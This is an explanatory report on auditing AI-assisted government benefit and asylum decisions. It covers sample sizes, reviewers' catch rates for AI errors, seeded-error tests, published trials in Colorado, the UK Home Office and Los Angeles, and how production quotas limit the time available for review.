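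n = n₀ ÷ (1 + n₀/N)

The Board expected 87.5 percent accuracy in appeals under its current system, wanted a margin of error of five percentage points and assumed it would issue 6,000 decisions a month. The first formula gives 1.96² × 0.875 × 0.125 ÷ 0.05², or about 168. Dividing by 1 + 168/6,000 gives 163.5, which rounds up to the 164 cases a month that Curda reported.

The required sample size depends little on the number of decisions. In fiscal year 2022 the Board decided about 1,960 appeals a month under the current system, and using that figure instead of 6,000 would reduce the sample to 155. For a million decisions a month, the sample would be 168. Changing the margin of error has a much larger effect, and halving it to 2.5 points would require about 600 cases.

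With a margin of five points either way, an accuracy rate of 87.5 percent means the error rate could be anything from 7.5 to 17.5 percent, so errors could more than double from one month to the next without the Board being able to tell. Combining twelve monthly samples narrows the margin to about 1.5 points. A yearly figure suits a body of judges and attorneys because their habits change slowly, but an AI system can change overnight, so the figure may average a good model version with a bad one.

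Agencies can also audit more files than they need to. The Veterans Benefits Administration assumed 80 percent accuracy everywhere, so it audited 246 claims a year from each office. GAO redid the calculation using each office's own workload and accuracy, and found that 158 would have been enough for Boston. Across all offices, the agency could have audited over 5,000 fewer claims, a cut of about 39 percent, and freed some 1,000 staff days for other work, such as targeted audits of error-prone claims. The agency's samples were still too small to rank the offices reliably. The accuracy ranges for the 35 highest-ranked offices overlapped with the leader's, so those offices may not have differed meaningfully.

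### From a sample to a number of wrong decisions

In fiscal year 2022, the Board found 144 faulty drafts out of 1,779, an error rate of 8.1 percent. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.081 × 0.919 ÷ 1,779), or about 1.3 points, so the true rate was probably between 6.8 and 9.4 percent. At those rates, about 1,610 to 2,200 of the 23,529 decisions under the current system that year would have had an error. Curda gave a slightly higher range, 1,620 to 2,220, probably because it came from a method that works better when errors are uncommon.

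Curda noted that judges may have corrected some of these errors before the decisions went out, but this can't have helped much. The best single estimate is about 1,900 faulty drafts, and the attorneys saw only 144 of them. Even if the judges had corrected all 144, about 1,760 would have gone out unread by the quality office.

The range accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. It does not cover errors that the attorneys missed, errors outside the Board's definition, or mistakes in the arithmetic, which one official did without anyone checking. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years that Curda examined. Under the 2024 procedure, a second official certifies the figures. Anyone judging an audit should ask for the raw counts and redo the calculation.

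If auditors find no errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if they had proved that every decision was right. They should use the rule of three instead, which says that after n files without an error, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of drawing n clean files in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is roughly 3/n. A hundred clean files are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 3 percent, or 300 wrong decisions in 10,000. To show that its rate is below 1 percent, an agency needs about 300 clean files.

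The VA Office of Inspector General sampled ten housebound overrides and found none faulty. The rule of three is rough for so few files, but the exact calculation still gives an upper limit of 26 percent, or about 2,900 faulty overrides. The office nevertheless concluded that all the housebound and calculator overrides were warranted. Its range for the overall error rate, 14 to 25 percent, probably leaves out this uncertainty, since a stratum with no sampled errors adds nothing to the usual margin of error.

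### A sample for 10,000 AI-drafted decisions

Suppose a benefits agency issues 10,000 decisions a month, each written entirely by an AI system and signed by a reviewer. The agency wants to know how many have the wrong outcome. It suspects that errors are more common in denials, long files, files with non-English evidence, and drafts from a newly installed model version.

Dividing the decisions by all four features would create 16 strata. With 120 files from each, auditors would have to read 1,920 files a month. The agency instead uses six strata, and separates grants from denials only where there are plenty of both.

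| Stratum | Decisions | Wrong in sample of 120 | Error rate | Estimated wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, English, short file, grant | 3,600 | 3 | 2.5% | 90 |
| Old version, English, short file, denial | 2,400 | 6 | 5% | 120 |
| Old version, English, long file, grant | 1,200 | 6 | 5% | 60 |
| Old version, English, long file, denial | 1,600 | 12 | 10% | 160 |
| Old version, evidence in another language | 400 | 30 | 25% | 100 |
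| New version, all files | 800 | 12 | 10% | 80 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **69 of 720** | **6.1% (weighted)** | **610** |

The unweighted rate, 69 out of 720, would be 9.6 percent. The weighted rate is 610 out of 10,000, or 6.1 percent, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

The overall error rate was 6.1 percent, but one in four claimants with evidence in another language got the wrong outcome (the range is about 19 to 31 percent). If the rate for this group had been 5 percent, the overall rate would have been 5.3 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. The agency could therefore publish much the same figure every month while decisions for these claimants got steadily worse. A simple random sample of 720 would have included only about 29 of their files, with perhaps seven of the sample's 44 errors, and nobody would have seen the pattern unless the audit form recorded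 the language of the evidence.

Most of the oversampled claimants are probably immigrants, and Ho and colleagues warn that a sample chosen by one trait may fall mainly on one ethnic group or sex. The agency should check that reviewers don't treat those claimants differently because they expect an audit. Reviewers might also take less care with files they think auditors will ignore.

The new model version has an error rate of 10 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for the old one. If it handled all 10,000 decisions and kept that rate, about 1,000 a month would be wrong instead of 580. With only 120 files, the gap could be due to chance, or the new version could have received harder cases. The auditors can check by reading the 12 files with errors. If nine of those decisions leave out the last pages of a scanned medical report, the program is the likely cause, and the agency can search all 800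 files for the same fault.

A faulty model version may repeat one error in every file with the same feature, whereas one human drafter's error is little evidence of what other drafters do. If the version drafted all 30,000 of an agency's decisions in a quarter and a tenth of the files had that feature, 3,000 cases could contain the error before a quarterly audit found it. The agency should record the model version on every file and draw a new sample whenever the version changes, before it moves the remaining cases to the new version.

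These figures don't measure whether decisions are better or worse than they would be without AI. To find out, the agency sends another 1,000 randomly chosen claims a month to officials who work without an AI draft. If staff chose the claims, they might keep the hardest ones away from the AI, which would bias the comparison in its favor. The additional 1,000 claims are not counted in the weighted rate. As far as possible, the auditors should not know which decisions had an AI draft.

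Suppose the auditors read 400 of the comparison decisions and find 32 wrong, or 8 percent. That error rate is 1.9 points higher than the rate for AI-drafted decisions, but the margin of error on the difference is about 3.2 points, so the agency can't yet say that AI has helped. Four months of similar results would halve the margin, which would be enough to show a difference. The whole plan requires auditors to read 1,120 files a month. At the pace of the VA's auditors in 2014, about five claims a day, that would take eleven people working full time.

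### Why Social Security may not select cases by judge

Under the federal regulation *Appeals Council initiates review*, the Social Security Administration may select cases for Appeals Council review through random samples or "selective" ones, which look for issues or facts that make an error more likely. Neither method may pick out cases by who decided them or which office issued the decision. The agency therefore may not divide these samples by judge, even though judges in the same office can decide similar claims differently. A parallel rule covers Supplemental Security Income, the agency's program for disabled and older people with little money.

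The restriction matters because the Appeals Council can overturn the decisions it reviews. Singling out generous judges, as the Bellmon Review did, gives their claimants an extra hurdle that other judges' claimants don't face. A random sample gives every judge's decisions the same chance of review.

Social Security can still examine one judge's work in other ways. In the "focused reviews" that Ho and colleagues describe, the agency looks at the judge's decisions afterwards to learn about their general quality.

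The rule probably would not stop Social Security from selecting cases by AI model version, because a version is neither a decisionmaker nor an office. But if only one hearing office used a new version, selecting by version would also mean selecting by office. The agency could avoid this by introducing each version in several offices at once and assigning claims to it at random.

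## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

If auditors find that 8 percent of signed decisions are wrong, they still don't know how many errors the reviewers caught. The reviewers may have corrected hundreds of bad drafts, or they may have signed every draft unchanged. To find out, auditors need a copy of each AI draft from before the review.

The final error rate depends on how often the drafts are wrong, how often reviewers fix them, and how often reviewers spoil good ones:

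final error rate = draft error rate × (1 − catch rate) + harmful overrides as a share of all drafts

Suppose an AI system recommends outcomes for 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers correct 30 of those, a catch rate of 30 percent, but also turn 10 correct recommendations into wrong decisions. With 70 missed errors and 10 new ones, 80 decisions are wrong, so the reviewers' 40 changes lowered the error rate only from 10 percent to 8 percent.

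Very different agencies can arrive at the same 8 percent:

| Agency | Drafts wrong | Catch rate | Harmful overrides | Decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 1% | 8% |
| C | 35% | 80% | 1% | 8% |

Agency A could abolish review without its claimants noticing a difference. Agency C has a terrible AI system but careful reviewers, so its error rate could triple if it cut their reading time. An audit of signed decisions can't distinguish between the two agencies, and neither can an acceptance test like Nevada's 90 percent threshold, which limits only the share of wrong drafts.

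An agency that keeps only the edited text can't calculate a catch rate at all.

### How many wrong drafts an audit needs

The catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers catch, so only wrong drafts count toward the sample. For an expected catch rate of 60 percent and a margin of error of ten percentage points, the usual sample-size formula gives 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1², or about 92 wrong drafts. If 5 percent of drafts are wrong, auditors would have to read about 1,840 random files to find that many. This would take 368 working days at five files a day, the pace of the VA's auditors in 2014.

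Auditors can save some of this work by handling changed and unchanged drafts separately. Suppose there are 10,000 claims with agency B's rates, and every outcome is either a grant or a denial. Reviewers change 400 outcomes. Auditors read all 400 and find that 300 changes were right and 100 were harmful. They then read a random 480 of the 9,600 drafts that reviewers left alone and find 35 wrong, which implies about 700 missed errors among the 9,600. The catch rate is therefore 300 out of 1,000, or 30 percent, with a range of roughly 25 to 39 percent. This takes 880 file readings. If the auditors had read only the 400 changed drafts, they would have found that three-quarters of the changes were right and probably concluded that review was working well.

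The other way to save work is to plant errors in the drafts. The agency then needs only about 92 wrong drafts, plus enough correct ones that reviewers can't assume every test file contains an error.

### Blind re-decision, seeded errors and random assignment

A saved draft is useful only if someone can determine whether it was right. In the most direct test, a second official decides the case again blind, and auditors compare the new outcome with both the draft and the signed decision. Each test takes as much work as a new decision.

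The weakness of having a second official decide the case blind is that officials disagree with each other even without AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites studies that found extreme variation among asylum judges even where courts assigned cases at random. If the second official grants a claim that the first refused, the first may have made an error, or competent people may differ on the case. An agency should first measure how often two officials disagree when neither has seen a draft. If they disagree 12 percent of the time, and blind re-decisions differ from AI-assisted decisions 14 percent of the time, ordinary disagreement could account for most of those differences. A third official can settle the disputed cases without knowing which decision was AI-assisted.

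The decision on the claim stands during the test, so the ethical risk is fairly low. But the agency will find people it wrongly refused, and it should commit in advance to reopening their cases. In asylum cases, the second official should work from the recording or transcript of the first interview, because a second interview would make someone describe torture or rape again for an audit.

In a seeded-error test, auditors take a closed or dummy file with a known correct outcome, put a mistake in the draft decision and give the file to a reviewer. It is best to use mistakes the AI system has made before, because invented ones may be too obvious. The agency must decide how much detail it wants, since dividing the errors into more kinds makes each catch rate less precise. If it spreads 92 seeded errors over five kinds, such as omitted evidence and wrong law, it will have about 18 of each and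 a margin of error of about 23 percentage points on each catch rate.

Seeding test files with errors probably makes reviewers look better at catching them than they are. If one test file in five contains an error but only one real draft in twenty does, reviewers may become more suspicious than they are with real drafts. They may also recognise a test file by its old dates. An agency can check for this by comparing the seeded results with those of a smaller audit of real drafts.

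Errors planted to test reviewers should never go into live claims, because the reviewer might miss one and the claimant might lose her income. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests. Managers shouldn't discipline individuals over the results, because a reviewer can do badly on a short test by chance. Someone who catches 60 percent of errors in the long run will miss all four errors in a four-error test about 2.6 percent of the time, so in an office of 100 such reviewers, two or three would appear to catch nothing.

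The plan for 10,000 decisions uses random assignment to create a comparison group, which shows whether officials decide better with an AI draft than without one. The agency can learn more by having the AI system draft every case and hiding the draft from officials in the comparison group. Auditors can then take the cases where the draft was wrong and compare the officials who saw it with those who didn't. If 80 percent of unaided officials get these cases right but only 50 percent of those who saw the draft do, the draft has misled many officials who would have decided correctly without it. This difference directly measures automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

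Random assignment needs many cases, and the agency gives up any time savings on the comparison group. It also means that chance decides how each claimant's case is handled. This seems defensible while nobody knows which treatment is better, as long as both meet the legal standard, everyone has the same right of appeal, and the agency stops the trial if one group does clearly worse.

It is hard to keep auditors from knowing which decisions had AI help. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes one experiment in which readers correctly identified 73 percent of the patient messages that GPT had written, but only half of the genuine ones. Removing headings and other standard formatting before the audit would help a little.

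### Colorado's unemployment trial

The most thorough published trial inside a benefits agency seems to be one in Colorado. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* how they built and tested an AI tool with the state's labour department and the US Department of Labor. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions before deciding the unemployment claim. The tool suggested topics to ask about and then drafted the questions. The trial therefore tested fact-finding, and no AI system summarised the evidence, recommended an outcome or wrote a decision.

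The tool was also built on a small model, far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Claimants' records had to stay on the department's own secure system, a restriction many agencies face, so the team took a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and trained it further on 46,000 examples from the department's files.

The department chose eight fairly experienced adjudicators, partly for their interest and availability. The team drew 200 old claims in which the worker had quit and gave each one to four adjudicators, two working with the tool and two without. Every adjudicator switched between the two conditions each week, so the team could compare the same person's work with and without AI. This produced 788 drafts, slightly fewer than planned because one adjudicator was promoted and left partway through. Six people from the department's quality assurance team and senior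 management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, making 1,598 comparisons without knowing who or what had written the drafts.

The adjudicators liked the tool. All eight called it useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Half of them thought it saved time. In fact it saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance. Questionnaires became a little longer, with 4.3 questions on average instead of 3.8. The quality results were more surprising:

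| Comparison | Comparisons made | What the judges preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with AI against adjudicator alone | 750 | No clear difference |
| AI alone against the questionnaire originally sent | 90 | AI 54%, original 31% |
| Adjudicator alone, in the trial, against the original | 105 | Trial version 56%, original 26% |
| Adjudicator with AI against AI alone | 202 | Adjudicator with AI, strongly |

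If Colorado had compared the tool only with its old files, it would have seen an improvement and bought the tool, although with 90 comparisons the improvement falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the adjudicators who worked without AI improved on the old files by at least as much. They may have been better than their average colleague, they had no backlog to clear, and people who know that researchers are watching often take more care. Any of these would also inflate a before-and-after comparison in a live agency that introduced AI together with new training and more attention from managers.

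The null result had one encouraging exception. Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. The judges rated these two adjudicators' questionnaires below their colleagues' when they worked without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. A tool that brings weaker officials up to the standard of stronger ones would be worth having, but this finding rests on two people whom the team grouped by their own survey answers.

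The trial also kept the unedited AI text. Adjudicators sent it unchanged 22 percent of the time and discarded it almost entirely 1 percent of the time. Magesh and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of over-reliance, and the judges' strong preference for edited versions shows that the adjudicators were improving the drafts. But nobody planted errors or counted those already in the drafts, so we can't tell from the trial what share of errors adjudicators caught. Some of the unchanged questionnaires may have contained mistakes that an adjudicator should have fixed.

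### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The Home Office's interview summariser uses AI to draft evidence summaries. A caseworker receives a summary of the applicant's interview and is supposed to check it against the transcript, which can be more than 50 pages long. The department piloted the tool in two offices for two eight-week periods in 2024, according to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). In the first period, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 did not. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

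Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 percent) faster, which implies that the task fell from about 72 minutes to 49. Caseworkers reported these times themselves, and the department chose their offices because they were available. Quality checkers examined a sample of decisions from both groups and found a similar proportion acceptable in each, but the evaluation doesn't give the sample size.

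Technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it, judged 9 percent inaccurate or incomplete, and removed those from the pilot. This was a sensible way to protect applicants, but it meant the pilot could not test whether caseworkers notice bad summaries, which requires showing them some. Any errors the caseworkers saw were ones the specialists had missed, and nobody counted those. The finding that quality held up applies to the tool when a specialist checks all of its output.

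The evaluation cites interviews as evidence against over-reliance. None of the 11 people interviewed after the second period felt that a summary had influenced a decision, but they wouldn't have known about any errors they missed.

The tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament from Alex Norris, then the minister responsible. A week earlier, when another MP asked about error rates, Norris had cited the pilot's figure of 9 percent. He told Parliament that caseworkers must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that the department was still setting out how it would evaluate the tool in use.

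Most of what is known about the months since then comes from ministers' letters and freedom of information replies that campaigners collected. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that the tool runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Specialists no longer screen every summary. They checked 203 between April and July 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, but does not explain the other 19. Specialists then reviewed 56 failed or flagged summaries a second time, and 30 failed again.

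One review found 22 percent of the sample unfit for use, and another found 15 percent. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the campaigners' point that both figures are well above the pilot's 9 percent. If the sample was random, the lower figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the true rate was probably between 10 and 20 percent. The comparison with the pilot is less certain because the definition of a failure changed. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries with missing information. According to Illingworth, a summary now fails only if specialists find it useless for getting oriented in the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score on that question can't fail it, so the failure rate might be higher still if serious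 omissions counted.

The campaigners also complain that the department checked only about 0.3 percent of summaries. That figure is based on an estimate of 70,000 cases over the four months, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote. The number of summaries checked matters more than the percentage. A random sample of 203 gives a usable national error rate whether the tool wrote 7,000 summaries or 70,000, but it is too small to show whether summaries are worse for, say, Eritrean applicants or for interviews through an interpreter.

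A more serious gap is that the Home Office checks both summaries and decisions but does not appear to connect the two. Its ordinary quality assurance checks whether the caseworker considered all the documents, but does not cover the summary. The department could start with the 30 summaries that failed twice. Where a caseworker had received the summary, auditors could read the decision to see whether the mistake carried over. Thirty cases would give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which is poor, but there is currently no public estimate of how often this happens.

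Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If 15 percent of some 70,000 summaries were faulty, caseworkers could have reported about 10,000. Voluntary reports can't show whether caseworkers noticed many of these and worked from the transcript without writing in, or didn't notice them.

Illingworth argues that the summary saves the 23 minutes only to the extent that it replaces the transcript, despite what ministers say about reading everything. This is slightly overstated, since a good summary could help someone read the same pages faster, and caseworkers in the pilot described the summaries as a refresher. But the suspicion is reasonable, and a legal opinion that the Electronic Immigration Network reported in March 2026 warned of "a significant risk" that caseworkers who rely on summaries will overlook relevant evidence.

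The Home Office told WIRED in October that it regularly monitors the tool and has committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspector was then considering whether to investigate. An evaluation that reported only time saved and caseworkers' opinions would not show what share of errors reviewers catch, which was also unknown in 2024.

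### Caseworkers who saw wrong answers

Since agencies have published so little, the best evidence on whether reviewers catch errors comes from experiments in which researchers knew which answers were wrong. In the experiment closest to benefits work, *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food assistance but don't decide claims.

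Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the program's rules, based on mistakes that agencies commonly make. A control group of 31 had no help. The other 94 saw a suggestion with every question, presented as a chatbot's. The researchers had written the suggestions into the test in advance and varied the share that were correct from 53 to 100 percent.

On average the suggestions helped a great deal. Unaided caseworkers scored 49 percent, and those with suggestions scored about 70 percent. But the average conceals what happened when a suggestion was wrong. The researchers looked separately at 35 questions on which language models had themselves produced wrong answers:

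| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion | Right with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 30% | 85% |
| Medium | 54% | 22% | 79% |
| Hard | 22% | 13% | 68% |
| All 35 | 38% | 19% | 73% |

When shown a wrong suggestion, caseworkers still answered correctly 19 percent of the time, which is in effect their catch rate. They got the same questions right twice as often when working alone. The results on easy questions are the most worrying. Three-quarters of the unaided caseworkers knew the answer, but most of those who saw a wrong suggestion abandoned the right answer or never worked it out.

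The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. They were wrong 27 percent of the time even when the chatbot's suggestion was correct. Those whose chatbot was 96 to 100 percent accurate scored only 76 percent, so they would have made far fewer errors by accepting every suggestion. In an agency, these rejections of correct advice would be harmful overrides, and with a highly accurate AI system they could easily outnumber the missed errors.

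This evidence is too weak to justify abolishing human review. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to consult manuals or search engines, and only 4 percent called the material very familiar. Over a third failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions, but the researchers kept them in the main results, reasoning that real caseworkers are distracted too. An official who decides such claims every day and has the rules open should do better. But experience made little difference within this group, and the caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04, and the caseworkers reported following about 70 percent of suggestions regardless of quality.

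Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a project report on the same trial, gives the headline result as a 40 percent average improvement in accuracy, presumably the relative increase from 49 to 70 percent. This is a fair summary of the average, but an agency that read only the headline would not learn that wrong suggestions halved accuracy. The project also ran a 14-week pilot with a real chatbot, which caseworkers tended to use less over time.

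### Law students who checked debt cases

People did much better in Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues' *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, and court staff check whether the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The researchers built an AI system that gave a recommendation on whether each of seven requirements was met. It quoted the passages it relied on, and users could open the original page with the quoted passage highlighted.

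The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the system. Each student reviewed 12 real cases from Los Angeles, with up to ten minutes for each. Three research assistants had independently marked every case, and their majority answer counted as correct.

Averaged across requirements, the students with AI were right about 94 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for those without it, and they were 26 percent faster. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the system's mistakes, but in a few cases for each requirement they accepted a wrong recommendation where unaided students had judged the case correctly.

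Averaged over the seven requirements, the system alone was right about 93 percent of the time, and the students improved on that by only about one percentage point, a difference that could be chance. If the students fixed more than half of the system's errors, which made up about 7 percent of recommendations, they must also have changed at least 2.5 percent of all recommendations from right to wrong. Harmful overrides therefore seem to have cancelled most of the benefit of catching errors.

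The study also gave students few serious defects to find. In each group, eleven evaluations involved a case that the court should have rejected outright. Unaided students rejected 73 percent of these and assisted students 82 percent, a difference of one evaluation.

Court staff have a harder job than the students did, because they spend about four minutes on a case and don't have the explicit checklist that both groups of students used. In 92 randomly chosen cases, the court had granted every request, though six contained defects that should have prevented any judgment. So even the unaided students were stricter than the court. The researchers are planning a year-long study with court staff, which should show whether people keep checking the citations once they use the tool routinely.

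Most of the requirements in this study were facts to look up, such as the date of the last payment. Reviewers can't decide from a highlighted quotation whether a claimant's pain would stop her from working, because that takes judgment.

### Evidence from medicine

Doctors have corrected machine-written text for longer than benefits officials have. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. If those figures are the percentages of notes with such errors, the catch-rate formula implies that reviewers fixed at least 88 percent of the faulty notes, because any errors they added to correct notes would have raised the final figure.

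This is the best result in any of these studies, but the conditions were favourable. Most of the notes contained errors, so nobody could get used to assuming that a note was right. Many speech-recognition errors also look wrong on the page. A modern AI draft contains fewer errors and reads smoothly, so its reviewer has less reason to be suspicious. The same review found that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

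Doctors have also tried using AI to draft replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that doctors in live pilots used the drafts sparingly and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. This suggests that they were reading the drafts, but it doesn't show how many errors they missed, because a doctor can edit heavily for tone and still leave a wrong dosage unchanged.

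*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports an experiment in which community health workers in India accepted more than half of a chatbot's wrong answers overall. They accepted 90 percent of its wrong answers when it presented itself as a friend, but 9.1 percent when it presented itself as the health department, and they still trusted 90 percent of the department version's correct answers. This is surprising, since an official label might be expected to make people more deferential, and the number of answers was probably small (one in eleven is 9.1 percent). Copying the label would be unwise. But if presentation can change the catch rate this much, an agency should rerun its seeded test whenever it redesigns the screen on which reviewers see a draft.

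### What might raise the catch rate

Agencies usually hope that training will make reviewers catch more errors, but the evidence for this is indirect. The law students all had the same training, so their results can't show what effect it had. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using a chatbot to look up answers, found that people who trusted the chatbot more did worse when it was wrong, as did people who considered themselves familiar with the topic. Scepticism and digital literacy helped. It may be possible to teach scepticism, but a reviewer who becomes sceptical of everything will also override more correct drafts.

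Warnings may also lead people to distrust accurate advice. Gosciak and colleagues considered adding notices about the chatbot's limits, and they cite earlier research that found this risk and little evidence that such notices work. Reviewers can't tell from a general warning which draft is wrong. A specific prompt, such as "the file contains two medical reports that this summary does not mention", seems more promising because reviewers can act on it, though none of these trials tested one.

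The case for linking to the evidence is better. Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which prose explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, and others in which links to sources reduced over-reliance. They also describe an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting the relevant passages of a legal complaint cut working time by 30 percent without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The Home Office left source references out of its pilot tool to keep the design simple, and some caseworkers said this was why the tool saved them little time. Adding source references would be an obvious improvement.

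However, links take reviewers only to the pages that the AI system used, not to a report it omitted. A reviewer who clicks every citation may come away more confident in a summary that left out the most important document. An agency could also list every document in the file that the draft doesn't cite.

Reviewers could also decide each case before seeing the AI draft. The food-assistance experiment is a good reason to try this, since 75 percent of unaided caseworkers answered the easy questions correctly and only 30 percent did after seeing a wrong suggestion. A caseworker who had already written down her answer would notice the conflict, but she might still accept the AI's answer, and none of the trials described here tested whether she would. Deciding first also takes up much of the time that the draft was supposed to save, so an agency might require it only for refusals or for a random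 share of cases. The written answers would also show auditors what reviewers thought before they saw the draft.

An agency can test any of these changes on its own staff by giving half of its reviewers the new screen or procedure and sending the same seeded errors to both halves. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60 to 75 percent, it would need about 150 seeded errors in each half, or three per reviewer if it has 100 reviewers. The agency should mix these with correct drafts to see whether the change also leads reviewers to introduce more errors into correct work.

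## Setting workloads that leave time for review

Reviewers can check sources and look for missing documents only if their production quota leaves them time. An auditor can judge whether it does by converting the quota into minutes per case.

### Three hours for a disability case

Social Security expects each full-time administrative law judge to issue 500 to 700 dispositions (decisions and dismissals) a year. Full-time federal employees are paid for 2,080 hours a year. If holidays, leave and training take up 280 of those, a judge who issues 600 dispositions has 1,800 hours for them, or three hours each.

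In that time the judge has to read the file, hold the hearing, reach a decision, write instructions for the decision writer and edit the draft. If the hearing takes 50 minutes, she has 130 minutes for everything else. The average file had 940 pages in fiscal year 2020, according to GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021), so she would have about eight seconds per page even if she spent all 130 minutes reading.

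Suppose the agency introduces AI systems that write full decisions, and doubles the quota because the drafts arrive faster.

| Dispositions a year | Total time per case | Time outside a 50-minute hearing | Time per page of a 940-page file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 h 36 min | 2 h 46 min | 11 seconds |
| 600 | 3 h | 2 h 10 min | 8 seconds |
| 700 | 2 h 34 min | 1 h 44 min | 7 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1 h 48 min | 58 min | 4 seconds |
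| 1,200 | 1 h 30 min | 40 min | 3 seconds |
| 1,400 | 1 h 17 min | 27 min | 2 seconds |

Going from 600 to 1,200 cases halves the total time per case, but the hearing takes as long as before, so the time outside it falls by more than two-thirds. Nevada's officials expect a referee to need 10 to 30 minutes to check an AI draft. If a Social Security judge with 40 minutes spent 30 of them on that check, she would have 10 minutes to read the file and decide the case.

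The reason for doubling the quota would also be mistaken, because decision writers draft most decisions and an AI system that drafts them mainly saves the writers' time. An evidence summary is more likely to save the judge's time. In the Home Office pilot, caseworkers with AI summaries reported reviewing transcripts 32 percent faster. If a judge who normally reads for 80 minutes saved the same share, she would gain about 26 minutes per case, enough to decide about 700 cases instead of 600.

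The Social Security Administration piloted human-written summaries in 2016. Senior attorneys summarised files with more than 1,000 pages of medical evidence and identified the key medical opinions. The agency suspended the pilot that December to deal with a backlog of unwritten decisions, and officials told GAO they had too little data to say whether it had worked.

The three-hour figure is an average. Dismissals usually take less time, which leaves more for the other cases. GAO also found that 38 of the 54 judges it surveyed in 2020 had worked unpaid time or given up annual leave in the previous year. An agency can't conclude that its quota leaves enough time just because people are meeting it.

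### Where Social Security's number came from

Social Security set the figure in 2007 as one of 38 measures to reduce its hearings backlog. The chief judge's memo said the figure was based on historical data and some judges' experience, but the agency kept no record of which data. Officials later said that most judges had already been issuing at least 500 dispositions a year. GAO found that only 34 percent had done so in fiscal year 2005, 41 percent in 2006 and 43 percent in 2007. Those percentages include judges who worked only part of the year, so the share among full-time judges would have been higher, but many of them must still have fallen short.

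The agency has kept the same number ever since, although the average file grew from 166 pages in 2008 to 940 in 2020. If a judge had 130 minutes outside the hearing to read each file, the time per page would have fallen from about 47 seconds to eight.

Between 2014 and 2020, the share of full-time judges who reached 500 dispositions ranged from a high of 81 percent in 2019 to a low of 18 percent in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted hearings. Officials attributed the 2019 result partly to closer oversight and partly to the nearly 700 decision writers the agency had hired over two years. More help with drafting probably lets judges finish more cases, but GAO did not examine whether the decisions were as good.

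Of the 54 judges GAO surveyed, 47 (87 percent) said the expectation was too high. The same number said the agency put too much emphasis on productivity, though 34 thought its emphasis on quality was about right. The judges came from six offices that GAO chose for variety, so the results don't represent all of the agency's roughly 1,350 judges.

When asked what affected their output, 44 of the judges named file size and 39 named the quality of the decision writers' work. In discussion groups, some described drafts with missing sections that took hours to fix, and some blamed the writers' own quotas. The agency required writers to reach 70 percent of the national average output in 2017, 80 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2019. A minimum tied to the average can keep rising, because the average goes up when slower staff speed up to meet the minimum. If working faster makes the writers' drafts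 worse, the judges lose time correcting them.

The agency has also limited high output. In the early 2010s, amid concern about judges who approved claims very quickly, including one in Huntington, West Virginia, it capped the cases it would assign to one judge at 1,200 a year. It later lowered the cap to 720. By 2021, a judge needed permission to exceed 700 dispositions.

In 2013, the judges' union sued, arguing that the quota interfered with judges' independence by pushing them to grant claims, since a grant takes less work to justify than a denial. In *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. It held that the complaint was about working conditions, which federal employees must pursue through civil service procedures. The court did not have to decide whether the quota had caused wrong decisions.

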